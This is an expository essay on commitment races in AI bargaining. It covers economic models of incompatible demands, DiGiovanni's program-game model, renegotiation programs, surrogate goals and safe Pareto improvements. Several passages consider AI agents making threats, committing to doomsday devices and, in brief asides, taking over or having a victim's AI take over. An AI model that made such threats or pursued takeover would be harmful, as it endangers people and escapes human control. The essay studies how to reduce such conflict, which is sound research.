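B has to know how the module works before it can trust A's commitment. But if B has a copy of the module, B could privately test a million arguments on it and present only the one that works, even if that argument is bad. A module that is right 99.9% of the time would still accept a thousand out of a million bad arguments.

A could let B test the module only a few times, or only on sample cases that A chooses. Either limit would make weaknesses harder for B to find, but would also give B less evidence that the module is fair. The agents could instead run copies of themselves in a secure box, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme for disclosing commitments, and release only the agreement the copies reach. They would still need to limit how many arguments B's copy can try.

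Macé and colleagues give three reasons why an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded, and all three apply to the module. Staying open may take more computation. The agent may expect to end up with beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Other agents may also respond differently to a closed-minded policy, which could be easier to simulate and therefore more effective as a commitment. A fixed list of acceptable protocols does better in all three respects, but an agent with only a list would have to reject the Raiffa solution.

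The two approaches can be combined. A could automatically accept anything on its list and consult the module only about proposals that give A at least as much as the least favourable option on the list. In the 100-unit example, that minimum is 60 units, so B's proposal of 67.5 would go to the module. If the module made an error, A could lose at most the difference between 60 units and what it would otherwise have got. However, A would still reject a proposal that gave it 59 units, even if there were a good argument for accepting it.

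### When the counterpart won't share a model

Kokotajlo also asked about agents that are otherwise reasonable but don't want to agree on a world-model. They may have good reasons. Some are protecting a secret, like the country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example that kept inspectors out because they would have found its weak point. Others may not represent their uncertainty in a form that A's protocol can use. For example, a protocol that requires both agents to report a prior excludes any agent that doesn't reason with priors.

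An agent may also refuse to receive information. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers an agent that wants to use a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet prove that it has committed to it. Its counterpart might commit to a high demand first, hoping to influence it. By refusing to learn about the counterpart's commitments until its own is ready, the agent can show that such a demand would have no effect. This is risky, because the counterpart may do the same. Still, an agent that won't talk yet may be willing to cooperate later, so A's protocol could allow it to postpone.

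If A trusted every refusal, agents with something to gain from secrecy would invent good reasons for refusing. Conditional disclosure helps when the other agent fears how A would use its information. In other cases, A could permit refusals but make sure that the other agent doesn't gain by refusing.

Suppose both agents accept the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B's cap is either 40 or 60. If B proves that its cap is 60, it gets 37.5 units. A could let B keep its cap secret as long as A gets 71.4 units, which is what A would get if the cap were 40. B would then give up 8.9 units for its privacy if its cap were 60, and nothing if it were 40. In either case, B would not gain by refusing to share a model, and it would not have to convince A that it had good reasons for refusing.

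This works only if A has thought of every model that matters. Suppose B's cap is 20, a possibility A overlooked. If B reports its model honestly, A gets 83.3 units and B gets 16.7. If B refuses to share a model, B gets all 20 units it can use and A gets 71.4.

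## Why might capable agents still lock in incompatible demands?

Two agents that can make any conditional commitment could always avoid an impasse by both committing to lower their demands if they clash. But an agent known to give way invites higher demands, so each has a reason not to make this commitment. Economists studied versions of this problem for decades before anyone applied it to AI.

### Binding yourself first

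Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, showed how a bargainer can gain power by giving up options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who tells the seller they won't pay more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe this. But the buyer could make an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that they won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than the house is worth, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

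The bet binds the buyer only as long as the third party refuses to cancel it. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise. An AI that commits by rewriting its own code would not have this weakness.

Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer absolutely binding. Whoever makes such an offer first wins. But if the two parties bargain by post, an offer binds its sender on signing, and the other party may sign an incompatible one before the letter arrives. A party known to be unreachable by post has an advantage, because the other party cannot deter it from committing by writing first. The other party then knows that it can prevent a stalemate only by not committing itself.

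### Gambling that the other side will give way

Schelling's letters cross because neither party knows what the other has signed. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford published a model in which parties risk an impasse because they don't know whether their commitments will hold. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, gives a simplified version:

1. Both parties announce their demands at the same time.
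2. If the demands clash, each party privately learns whether it can back down for free or is bound, meaning that backing down would cost it more than everything at stake.
3. Each party then sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. If both back down, each gets the other's offer plus half of whatever is left.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, each could use all 100, and each has a 20% chance of being bound. The table shows their average payoffs, with A's listed first, if each demands either 50 or 60 units.

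| | B demands 50 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 50 | 50, 50 | 43.2, 52.8 |
| A demands 60 | 52.8, 43.2 | 48, 48 |

Choosing what to demand is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent does better by demanding 60, whatever the other demands, because the other will probably be free to back down. But if both demand 60, then in one encounter out of 25 both are bound to their demands and get nothing.

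Dutta proves that if the chance of being bound is below 50%, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. Firmer commitments can make impasse much more likely. If the chance is 90%, in one equilibrium both agents demand 95 units, fail to agree 81% of the time and average 9.5 units each. Neither can gain by making a compatible demand, because the other's demand leaves it only 5 units.

In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, each commitment holds or fails with a fixed probability, and both parties demand everything. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2010) explains why a small chance of failure matters so much.

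Suppose B has committed to demanding all 100 units and commitments never fail. A gets nothing whether it commits or not, so it has no reason to commit. Now suppose each commitment has an independent 10% chance of failing, and the agents split the units evenly if neither holds. If A stays flexible, it gets 50 units when B's commitment fails, an average of 5. If A also commits to demanding everything, it averages 9.5, mostly from cases where its own commitment holds and B's fails.

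A should therefore commit if making the commitment uses up less than 4.5 units. The same is true of B, so both commit and 81% of their encounters end in an impasse. At a failure rate of 1%, A would gain only about half a unit by committing against a committed B, so it would do so only if making the commitment used up less than that.

Agents can also lock in incompatible demands when their commitments are perfectly reliable. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) study irrevocable commitments that have a small cost. One party gets everything in each of the two equilibria where neither randomises, and the only symmetric equilibrium has a high probability of disagreement. Suppose committing costs one unit and each agent can either demand everything or stay flexible. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits 98% of the time, so they make incompatible demands in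 96% of encounters.

### When a greedy demand backfires

In these models, a greedy demand can be as easy to defend as a modest one, but it can also make it harder for the other side to give in. Suppose A demands 80 of the 100 units and B demands 60, and either would lose the equivalent of 30 units by backing down. If A accepted B's offer, it would get 40 units and keep 10 after that loss. If B accepted A's offer, it would get only 20 units and end up worse off than with no deal. B therefore holds firm and A gives way.

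Each agent now wants to be the less greedy of the two. Dutta proves that this incentive eliminates the risk of disagreement when both agents face the same uncertain cost of backing down and each gets a slightly noisy estimate of it before deciding whether to do so. The proof assumes that the cost can take any value in a wide enough range and that the agents don't choose their demands at random. If their costs are independent, the risk disappears when high costs are likely enough.

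The parties can also avoid an impasse if they know from the start how much each would lose by backing down, and if that loss grows with the size of the concession. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, finds that such parties reach efficient agreements, but the party that would lose more by backing down gets more. If each agent loses nine units for every unit it concedes, A gets between 47.4 and 52.6 units. If A instead loses 18 units for every unit it concedes, while B still loses nine, A gets between 64.3 and 67.9. So each agent still has a reason to make its own commitments harder to break.

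Commitments do less damage if they expire. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), the parties begin with incompatible commitments that lapse at random, and they agree once one commitment lapses. The conflict delays agreement, and the terms are more equal if commitments lapse sooner. In Miettinen and Perea's model, commitments last for only one round of offers and the parties agree immediately. But an AI might be able to make a commitment that never expires and that it would not break no matter how much it lost by keeping it, so these milder results may not apply to it.

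People also do better than some of the models predict. In an experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of participants divided €12. One proposed a division, and the other could commit beforehand to a minimum. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing, so a selfish responder should have committed to demanding €10. Responders instead committed to roughly half of the money. When both participants could commit, both chose demands close to an even split. In the later rounds they wasted almost no money, whereas participants without the option to commit still wasted some. This is encouraging, but the even split gave participants an obvious division to agree on.

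### A model of AI bargaining

The economic models specify which commitments the parties can make and when. Anthony DiGiovanni's model, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in June 2026, leaves much more open. It divides the interaction between two AI agents into two phases.

In the pre-bargaining phase, an agent can do three things at any moment:

- It can commit to constraints on how it will bargain, up to and including a complete program.
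- It can open or close information channels through which it would learn about the other agent's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking about possible strategies or developing better ways to prove its commitments.

The bargaining phase begins when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. Each program then outputs its agent's demand and what the agent will do if talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each agent carries out the action its program specified, which might mean walking away or starting a conflict.

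A program can take the other program into account. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept. Otherwise, it insists on at least half and fights if the other refuses.

Agents can commit in stages. An agent could first hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or add strong norms of impartiality to a published specification that others can audit. It could then choose its full program when it knows more.

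DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information. This excludes two of the usual explanations for conflict, bluffing and lying about the facts. The model has only two agents and does not explicitly represent reputation. But DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents maximise expected utility, commit simultaneously or hold accurate beliefs about each other's commitments.

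### Why accommodation invites higher demands

Conditional commitments can solve what *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* calls collective action problems, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents agree on which efficient outcome to aim for. They help less with bargaining problems.

DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a follow-up to the two-phase model, considers three ways in which agents might try to make their demands compatible there.

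Suppose A has registered its program on a trusted server. B could read it before committing and choose a compatible program. But A has an incentive to include a clause that demands more from anyone who reads the program first, because such an agent probably intends to adapt and so will probably accept the higher demand.

Suppose A's program demands 50 of the 100 units from an agent that hasn't looked and 80 from one that has. B then gets 20 units by looking. If B instead commits blindly to demanding 50, it gets 50 if A's demand is compatible and nothing if it isn't. B expects more units from committing blindly if it thinks the demands are more than 40% likely to be compatible. It may therefore accept a considerable risk of conflict, depending on its values and its attitude to risk.

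Agents would do better as a group if none of them penalised others for looking at their programs. But B has to decide whether to look at A's program before it knows what the program contains. B decides not to look because it expects programs in general to penalise looking, whether or not A's does.

The penalty works only if A can tell that B looked, but A doesn't need a sophisticated program for this. A could watch the server and commit to a high demand as soon as B reads whatever is there.

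In the comments on Kokotajlo's post about commitment races, one commenter suggested a similar idea for the game of Chicken. A driver could wear a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, and add a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. Kokotajlo replied that this driver would lose to one with only a blindfold, because the scanner lets its owner react to an opponent who won't react in turn. The commenter answered that going without the scanner helps only if the other driver knows there isn't one.

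B could commit without first looking at A's commitment, and choose a program that lowers its initial demand if it is incompatible with A's. If both agents had done this, they would have avoided every impasse. But A can choose a program that demands more from any program that lowers its demand in this way. If B expects that, it may prefer a program that doesn't adapt.

An agent that accepts several bargaining solutions under Clifton's proposal faces the same problem. (DiGiovanni notes that the renegotiation programs he developed with colleagues are different, because an agent that raises its demand in response to one loses the chance to renegotiate.)

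**Relying on a shared way of thinking.** If A and B make decisions in similar enough ways, each might treat its own choice as determining the other's, even if they can't communicate. Each could then make a fair demand and expect the other to do the same.

Two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure, which DiGiovanni defines as the whole process that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice of program. They could model the negotiation differently, pay attention to different evidence about other agents, or use different shortcuts when an exact calculation is too hard. Even agents with the same procedure could choose different programs if they had seen different evidence.

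DiGiovanni concludes only that compatible demands are not guaranteed. The argument doesn't show that capable agents will inevitably clash, or that risking a clash would be rational for them. How often they clash depends on what they believe about each other.

### Should we expect an equilibrium?

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's program is the best reply to the program the other has actually chosen. If the agents always reached an equilibrium in which neither randomizes, and every such equilibrium were efficient, they would never clash. DiGiovanni argues that we shouldn't assume they will reach one.

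There are so many possible conditional commitments that each agent will be unsure which one the other has chosen. If an agent learns enough to make an equilibrium likely, that equilibrium may be worse for it, because the other agent can demand more from an agent that checks its opponent's commitment before making its own. Each agent therefore has a reason to remain uncertain until it has committed. DiGiovanni knows of no standard justification for expecting Nash equilibrium that explicitly accounts for this incentive.

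One objection is that rational agents will have well-calibrated beliefs. They can study each other's past behaviour, and some theorems show that rational learning can lead to equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that past behaviour may be a poor guide to the encounter that matters. Even if B was flexible in a hundred small disputes that a court could settle, A still has to guess how B will behave in a much larger dispute with no court. B's beliefs about other agents will also have changed in the meantime. Several forecasts could fit the same record, as in Clifton's example of the ultimatum game.

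Another objection is that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by asking what it would do in their place. This works if there is only one rational thing to do. If there are several, DiGiovanni expects agents to fall into clusters whose members reason alike, so this method would be accurate within a cluster but not between clusters. If A and B are in different clusters, each may predict most of its counterparts correctly and still be wrong about the other.

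DiGiovanni argues against using human behavior as evidence that agents will reach equilibrium, because people routinely depart from it even in games much simpler than a choice among conditional commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment gives mixed evidence. Responders asked for far less than the predicted equilibrium demand when only they could commit, but when both participants could commit, their even splits matched one of the game's many equilibria. Fairness seems to have guided them better than the calculation game theorists would have recommended.

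DiGiovanni proposes modelling each agent as an individual making decisions under uncertainty. Other agents' choices are then facts about the world, like the weather, and the task is to work out what an agent might believe about them and why. An explanation of why B refuses to adapt should state what B expects to happen if it adapts, and why B expects that, rather than just saying that B "doesn't want to be exploited".

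The economic results remain relevant without the equilibrium assumption. In the example with a 10% failure rate, an agent that can either demand everything or stay flexible does better by demanding everything, whatever the other does. Two such agents will clash most of the time, even if neither knows what the other is planning.

### Will capable agents find a way out?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who will, "in some sense, act like idiots" when they meet an apparently committed opponent. A capable agent would refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable, and committing earlier would not help a bully avoid this. He expects sufficiently smart agents to bargain in a way that gives neither a reason to try to outwit the other.

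Yudkowsky developed an earlier decision theory because it seemed implausible that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The suspicion that they could do better led to progress, and Yudkowsky recommends the same suspicion about commitment races. But Yudkowsky also acknowledges that a basic structural problem remains unsolved, and says the proposal describes what a solution should look like but does not derive one.

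An asymmetric bargaining problem can have several outcomes that seem fair, which weakens the analogy with the Prisoner's Dilemma. One critic added that well-informed people still disagree about the foundations of decision theory, which is some evidence that not all capable agents will converge.

Martín Soto argues that an agent's early beliefs can trap it. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. This is a good answer to the penalty for looking, because if B has settled beforehand that A's program won't affect B's demand, A gains nothing by demanding more when B looks at the program. But then looking doesn't help B avoid a clash either.

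Soto agrees that the information itself is harmless, but it is hard to decide how much a demand should depend on it. More dependence lets an agent adapt to a counterpart that won't concede, but also lets others exploit the agent. Which policy is better depends on the agent's prior, and agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies.

Suppose two agents each start by believing that 70% of counterparts will give way to a firm demand for 80 of the 100 units. Each therefore expects the demand to yield 56 units on average, compared with 50 from an even split. By studying each other, they might discover that neither will give way. But if each expects to lose bargaining power by letting such discoveries affect its demand, it will commit without using them. Both then demand 80 and get nothing, although each followed the policy that looked best given its beliefs. Soto sees no convincing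 reason to think that most superintelligent agents will start with beliefs that avoid this outcome.

Kokotajlo is more optimistic. He agrees with Yudkowsky that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle commitment races well, but worries that the first AGIs may not be that rational. Their developers could build in a narrow concern for consequences, or an AGI could pick it up from standard textbooks and get caught in a race before it learned anything better.

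Kokotajlo is optimistic partly because agents may have defences against exploitation. An AGI could have a rule against letting itself be exploited, and revise its understanding of exploitation as it learned more. It could also learn from the many attempts in human history to deal with oaths, threats and rival ideas of fairness. If many agents have such defences, bullying leads to damaging fights and may unite others against the bully, so fewer agents will want to commit to it.

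These defences make it less profitable to threaten an agent, but they don't protect it from a counterpart that has already committed to a high demand and won't reconsider. Kokotajlo accepts this limit. An agent that never gives in can avoid being exploited but still suffer badly in a conflict.

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, doubts that commitment races have a good solution even in theory. Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and says others seem to be stuck at the same point. Dai considers commitment races a fundamental challenge to decision theory, which means we still need to work out what agents should do, as well as how to get AI systems to do it. Perhaps the best that agents can do is race as cleverly as possible, or combine racing with trade and cooperation.

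Kokotajlo largely agrees about the theory. There may be no simple decision rule that does well among many different agents that can learn about each other and modify themselves. But Kokotajlo thinks a wise person with good tools and plenty of time might do better than any such rule, and that AI systems could be designed to reason more like that person.

Dai and Kokotajlo also disagree about how reassuring human experience is. Kokotajlo points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Dai replies that people often give in to threats, and that AI systems which learn from people or defer to them may be no better. The consequences could also be worse, because human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, while a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI loyal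 to it and then let that AI take over.

Kokotajlo thinks AI designers can partly avoid choosing a bargaining strategy by leaving the choice to more capable systems. Those systems could also postpone it, by not thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until they have found a policy they trust. A critic in the same discussion agreed that this was the most promising approach, but only if designers first add safeguards to limit the damage from incompatible demands.

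## What can be guaranteed without agreement on a fair division?

Agents can limit the damage from incompatible demands without agreeing on what a fair division would be. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties that would go to war over a territory if negotiations failed. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both can still demand as much as before in the negotiations, but if the negotiations fail, they avoid the losses of a war.

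### Safe Pareto improvements

The lottery is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves each at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies such changes for players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players trust their representatives' skill but can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. They can tell the representatives to use only some of the available strategies, or to pursue payoffs that differ from the players' own. These instructions are an SPI if every player is certain to do at least as well as if the representatives had played the original game.

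An older example is the surrogate goal. An agent that expects threats gives its successor an extra goal that doesn't matter to the original agent, hoping others will threaten the new goal instead of the old ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016, and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

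Suppose a threatener demands a payment of 20 and will otherwise destroy the target's data centre. Carrying out the threat would cost the target 100 and the threatener 10. If the target refuses half the time and the threatener always follows through, the target loses 60 on average and the threatener gains 5.

Now suppose the target builds a successor that hates it when anyone computes a certain meaningless number. Computing it would use up 9.9 worth of the threatener's computing power. The successor is as likely to pay to prevent this as to save the data centre. The threatener does slightly better by threatening to compute the number than by threatening the data centre, and gains 5.05 on average. By its original goals, the target loses only 10, because refusing no longer causes any real damage.

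Carrying out the surrogate threat should leave the threatener only slightly better off than carrying out the real one. If computing the number reduced the threatener's payoff by only 1, the threatener would gain 9.5 on average and have more reason to make threats in the first place. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* adds that a target may have to offer a larger discount if the threatener doubts that the target will treat the two threats alike.

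Unlike a surrogate goal, which changes what one agent cares about, a renegotiation clause leaves both agents' goals alone and changes what they do after their demands clash. In an example from the agenda, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands half the say over those values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation clauses, they make the same demands, but if these clash, each proposes that they both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The proposals match, so B doesn't set off the device, and the agents end up in a less destructive conflict.

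### A clash in the Scheduling Game

It is less obvious that each agent would choose to include such a clause. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give conditions under which it would in their paper on program games, in which programs read each other before acting. Their main example is the Scheduling Game, the meeting-time problem described earlier. The table shows the payoffs for the two people, here called Ana and Ben, with Ana's first.

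| | Ben's assistant picks slot 1 | Ben's assistant picks slot 2 | Ben's assistant picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ana's assistant picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ana's assistant picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ana thinks Ben's program will either insist on slot 2 or adapt, giving way only if her program always picks slot 1.

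If Ana's program always picks slot 1, she gets 3 against the adapting program and 0 against the insisting one. If it always picks slot 2, she gets 1 against either. So she should insist on slot 1 if she thinks Ben's program has more than a one in three chance of adapting. If Ben reasons the same way, both insist and they never meet.

They would also fail to meet if both submitted adapting programs. Each program would detect that the other doesn't always insist, and would pick its owner's favourite slot.

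DiGiovanni and colleagues call this kind of situation a subjective equilibrium. Each player's program is the best one given that player's beliefs about the other, but those beliefs may be wrong, unlike in a Nash equilibrium. For agents that commit without knowing what they will face, a result that covers every subjective equilibrium is therefore more useful than one that covers only Nash equilibria.

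### A program that renegotiates

A renegotiation program has two parts. One is a default program, which can be anything its owner might otherwise have submitted. The other is a renegotiation function, which replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. Ana's program would work as follows:

1. Check whether Ben's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, play the default program against it.
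2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Look up what Ana's renegotiation function would replace that outcome with, and what Ben's would.
4. If the replacements are the same, play Ana's part in the new outcome.
5. If they differ, play Ana's part in the original one.

Suppose both default programs insist, and both renegotiation functions replace any clash with slot 3. Each program determines that the defaults would clash and that the replacements match, so it picks slot 3. Ana and Ben get 1 each instead of 0.

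Ana loses nothing by adding this clause, provided Ben's program doesn't penalise her for it. If Ben's program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different replacement, the outcome is the same as without the clause. If both programs propose the same replacement, she does at least as well as she would have otherwise. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player can turn any program into a renegotiation program without expecting to do worse, as long as the other players' programs don't penalise the change.

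However, the players need to have chosen the same replacement. Ana might want to replace a clash with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, while Ben wants slot 3. In the territorial dispute, one side might accept only a lottery based on the odds of winning the war, while the other accepts only a lottery with even odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It resembles the original bargaining problem, so the agents could fail to agree again.

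### Naming a set of outcomes

To reduce this risk, each player can name a set of acceptable replacements instead of one. The programs find the outcomes in both sets and use a selection rule to pick one that is efficient among them. If the sets don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

The players must use the same selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this does not create another bargaining problem. A player who dislikes a rule can compensate by naming a different set, so neither has much reason to hold out for a particular rule. The players still have to coordinate on a rule, much as they do on a programming language.

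The owner of a fixed set can miss out on a better deal. Suppose the assistants can also agree on lotteries, and Ana's program will accept only one replacement for a clash: an 80% chance of slot 1 and a 20% chance of no meeting. This lottery is worth 2.4 to Ana and 0.8 to Ben. If Ben's program accepts only slot 3, adding slot 3 to Ana's set would get her 1 instead of 0. But if his program accepts both slot 3 and the lottery, the selection rule might then pick slot 3, and she would get 1 instead of 2.4.

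She can avoid this by making her set depend on Ben's program. Her program first works out what would happen without the addition, then adds only outcomes that are at least as good for both players. If the result would be a clash, her program adds slot 3. If it would be the lottery, her program leaves slot 3 out and adds outcomes worth at least 2.4 to Ana and exactly 1 to Ben. DiGiovanni and colleagues call programs of this type conditional set-valued renegotiation programs.

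### The Pareto meet minimum theorem

The Pareto meet minimum (PMM) is the payoff profile that gives each player the least it gets in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. The worst of these for Ana is slot 2, which gives her 1, and the worst for Ben is slot 1, which gives him 1. The PMM is therefore 1 each. (Slot 3 happens to give the players exactly these payoffs, although it isn't efficient itself.)

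The theorem concerns programs that would leave somebody with less than this. Each player extends its set by adding every outcome that meets two conditions:

- The player itself gets at least its PMM payoff, and at least what it would have got without the extension.
- The other player gets exactly its PMM payoff, or what it would have got without the extension if that is more.

If the programs would otherwise clash, Ana and Ben each add outcomes that give the other exactly 1 and themselves anything from 1 to 3. The only outcome they both add gives each of them 1.

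Ana can't lose by extending her set as long as Ben's program doesn't respond by removing outcomes she likes. If Ben's program accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes. If the programs would otherwise have failed to agree, any new agreement is at least as good for her as the clash. If they would have agreed anyway, the added outcomes are at least as good for both players as that agreement. The theorem requires a selection rule that never leaves a player worse off when such outcomes are added to the set.

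DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, each player weakly prefers the extended version of its program. If both use extended versions, each gets at least its PMM payoff, and each program is still optimal given its owner's beliefs. The proof also covers more than two players. Matthew Rabin had earlier derived the same minimum for players who talk before a game, but his result requires that they know each other's strategies.

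A player who weakly prefers the larger set may be indifferent, so the guarantee also needs the assumption that an indifferent player will choose the larger set. This seems reasonable, because Ana strictly gains from the larger set if there is any chance that the programs would otherwise clash and that Ben's program would accept something she has added.

### Why not offer more?

Ana and Ben settle for 1 each, although they could get 2 each by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2. If Ana's program also offered the coin toss, Ben would have a reason to remove slot 1 from his set. Ana would then get 2 from a program that might otherwise have given her 3. The extension in the theorem doesn't create this incentive, because it never offers Ben more than he would get by giving Ana her favourite outcome.

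The theorem's minimum can't be raised without stronger assumptions. Suppose Ana is confident that Ben's program will accept slot 1, and Ben is confident that Ana's will accept slot 2. Neither sees any reason to offer the other more than 1, so each gets 1.

Even repeated renegotiation might not help much. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate over many rounds, and construct beliefs under which both players gain in every round but finish barely above the minimum. Each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the end, and so concedes as little as possible. For example, if both conceded 0.01 in each of ten rounds, they would both finish with 1.1.

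### How much is the guarantee worth?

In the 100-unit example, A gets at least 60 units in every efficient division, but B may get none, so the theorem guarantees A 60 units and B nothing. B can safely offer A those 60 units because B has no use for them, but the guarantee leaves the other 40 unallocated.

If B could use all 100 units, the guarantee would be worth nothing to either agent. It helps an agent only when failing to agree is worse for that agent than giving in completely.

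This is often true of wars. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a less formal account of the theorem by Macé and colleagues, describes two countries dividing a territory worth 100. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that lowers each one's payoff by 50. The worst efficient outcome for either country is to give up the whole territory and get 0, so the theorem guarantees each at least 0. More generally, the theorem rules out mutual annihilation if both sides would rather accept any demand than be annihilated.

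The table compares the guarantee with the Nash solution in these examples and in the asymmetric concert game. The first player's payoff comes first.

| Situation | If demands clash | Guaranteed minimum | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 100 units, B can use 40 | 0, 0 | 60, 0 | 60, 40 |
| 100 units, both can use all of them | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 3, 1.5 |
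| Territory worth 100 | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

The guarantee gets weaker as agents become able to demand more from each other. Suppose B owns 50 other units that it could hand over to A. There is then an efficient outcome in which B loses all of them, so its guaranteed payoff falls from 0 to −50. The theorem would no longer rule out a fight in which B lost 30.

### Would the other agent punish renegotiation?

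DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain their counterparts won't punish them for extending their sets. They argue that Ben has no reason to punish Ana, because the outcomes she adds never benefit him at her expense.

In an update at the top of the informal account, DiGiovanni agrees with Lukas Finnveden that this argument is questionable, because an unconditional offer to fall back on slot 3 makes it less risky for Ben to be stubborn.

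Suppose Ana's program is certain to accept a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, and might also accept slot 2. Ben can agree to the coin toss for a payoff of 2, or hold out for slot 2, which would give him 3. If he gets nothing when Ana's program refuses, he should hold out only if he thinks the chance that it will accept is more than two in three. If the programs instead fall back on slot 3, he gets 1 when it refuses, so he should hold out if he thinks the chance is more than one in two. By offering this fallback, Ana could therefore lead Ben to hold out when he would otherwise have agreed to the coin toss.

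As a fix, DiGiovanni proposes that Ana's program offer the fallback only if Ben's program bargains no harder than it would have without the offer. Ben would then lose the fallback if he held out because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this is promising but is not very confident that it works. The objection doesn't affect the proof, which assumes that nobody punishes renegotiation, but it does make that assumption harder to justify.

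Another objection in the agenda is that an agent might avoid detailed information about its counterpart for fear of being exploited, and check only whether the counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all. It could then refuse to take part and demand more from any counterpart that uses them. Wording the offer more carefully would not help, because the agent would never read it.

### What else does the theorem assume?

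The programs must be able to read each other in great detail. Ana's program has to recognise that Ben's is a renegotiation program, which could be difficult if different developers wrote them. It must also work out what Ben's program would have done if hers had been different. The conditional offer requires this too, since "bargains no harder than it would have" refers to a negotiation that never takes place.

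Surrogate goals may be easier to check. If an agent fully delegates to a successor with a surrogate goal, others might only need to verify that the successor has that goal. DiGiovanni lists this as a question to investigate.

The players also have to choose their programs independently. Neither can see the other's choice first, and each must either believe that its own choice is almost no evidence about the other's or ignore any such evidence. But agents in a commitment race may announce their commitments early to influence others. An agent that offers to renegotiate first might also reveal private information, such as how much it fears a conflict. In unpublished work, DiGiovanni has found that the central argument doesn't seem to require simultaneous choices, but says this needs more careful checking.

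Finally, the theorem assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs. Suppose A and B disagree about B's cap in the 100-unit example and their demands clash. A thinks the cap is 40, so it expects at least 60 units from any efficient division. B thinks the cap is 60, so it thinks an efficient division could leave A with as little as 40. A adds outcomes that give it at least 60 units, and B adds outcomes that give A exactly 40. The sets don't overlap, so both agents get nothing.

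They could settle on 40 units for A and none for B if they also accepted outcomes that are worse for both of them. But A would then get 20 units less than the theorem would guarantee if they agreed on a cap of 40. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that conditional disclosure of private information could extend their approach to agents with hidden payoffs. That would help if B could prove its cap, but not if both agents had seen the same evidence and still disagreed.

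### Higher demands in anticipation

A safe Pareto improvement makes agents better off for any given set of original strategies. But agents that expect this protection may choose different strategies, just as people with insurance may take more risks.

In the territorial dispute, suppose one country can secure an even split worth 50, or demand 80 with a 65% chance that the other side will accept. If a refusal leads to war, the higher demand is worth 0.65 × 80 − 0.35 × 50, or 34.5, so the country prefers the even split. If a refusal leads to the guaranteed minimum of 0, the higher demand is worth 52, so the country makes it. The availability of a safe Pareto improvement has then made the other country worse off, because it could have had 50 and now gets either 20 or 0.

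Other agents may therefore refuse to take part unless they have some assurance about demands. The agenda considers two conditions:

- **Participation independence:** an agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

The country that raises its demand to 80 can satisfy the first condition and still violate the second. If it commits without seeing the other side's choice, it demands 80 whether or not the other side takes part. But it would have demanded 50 if it had known the other side wouldn't take part.

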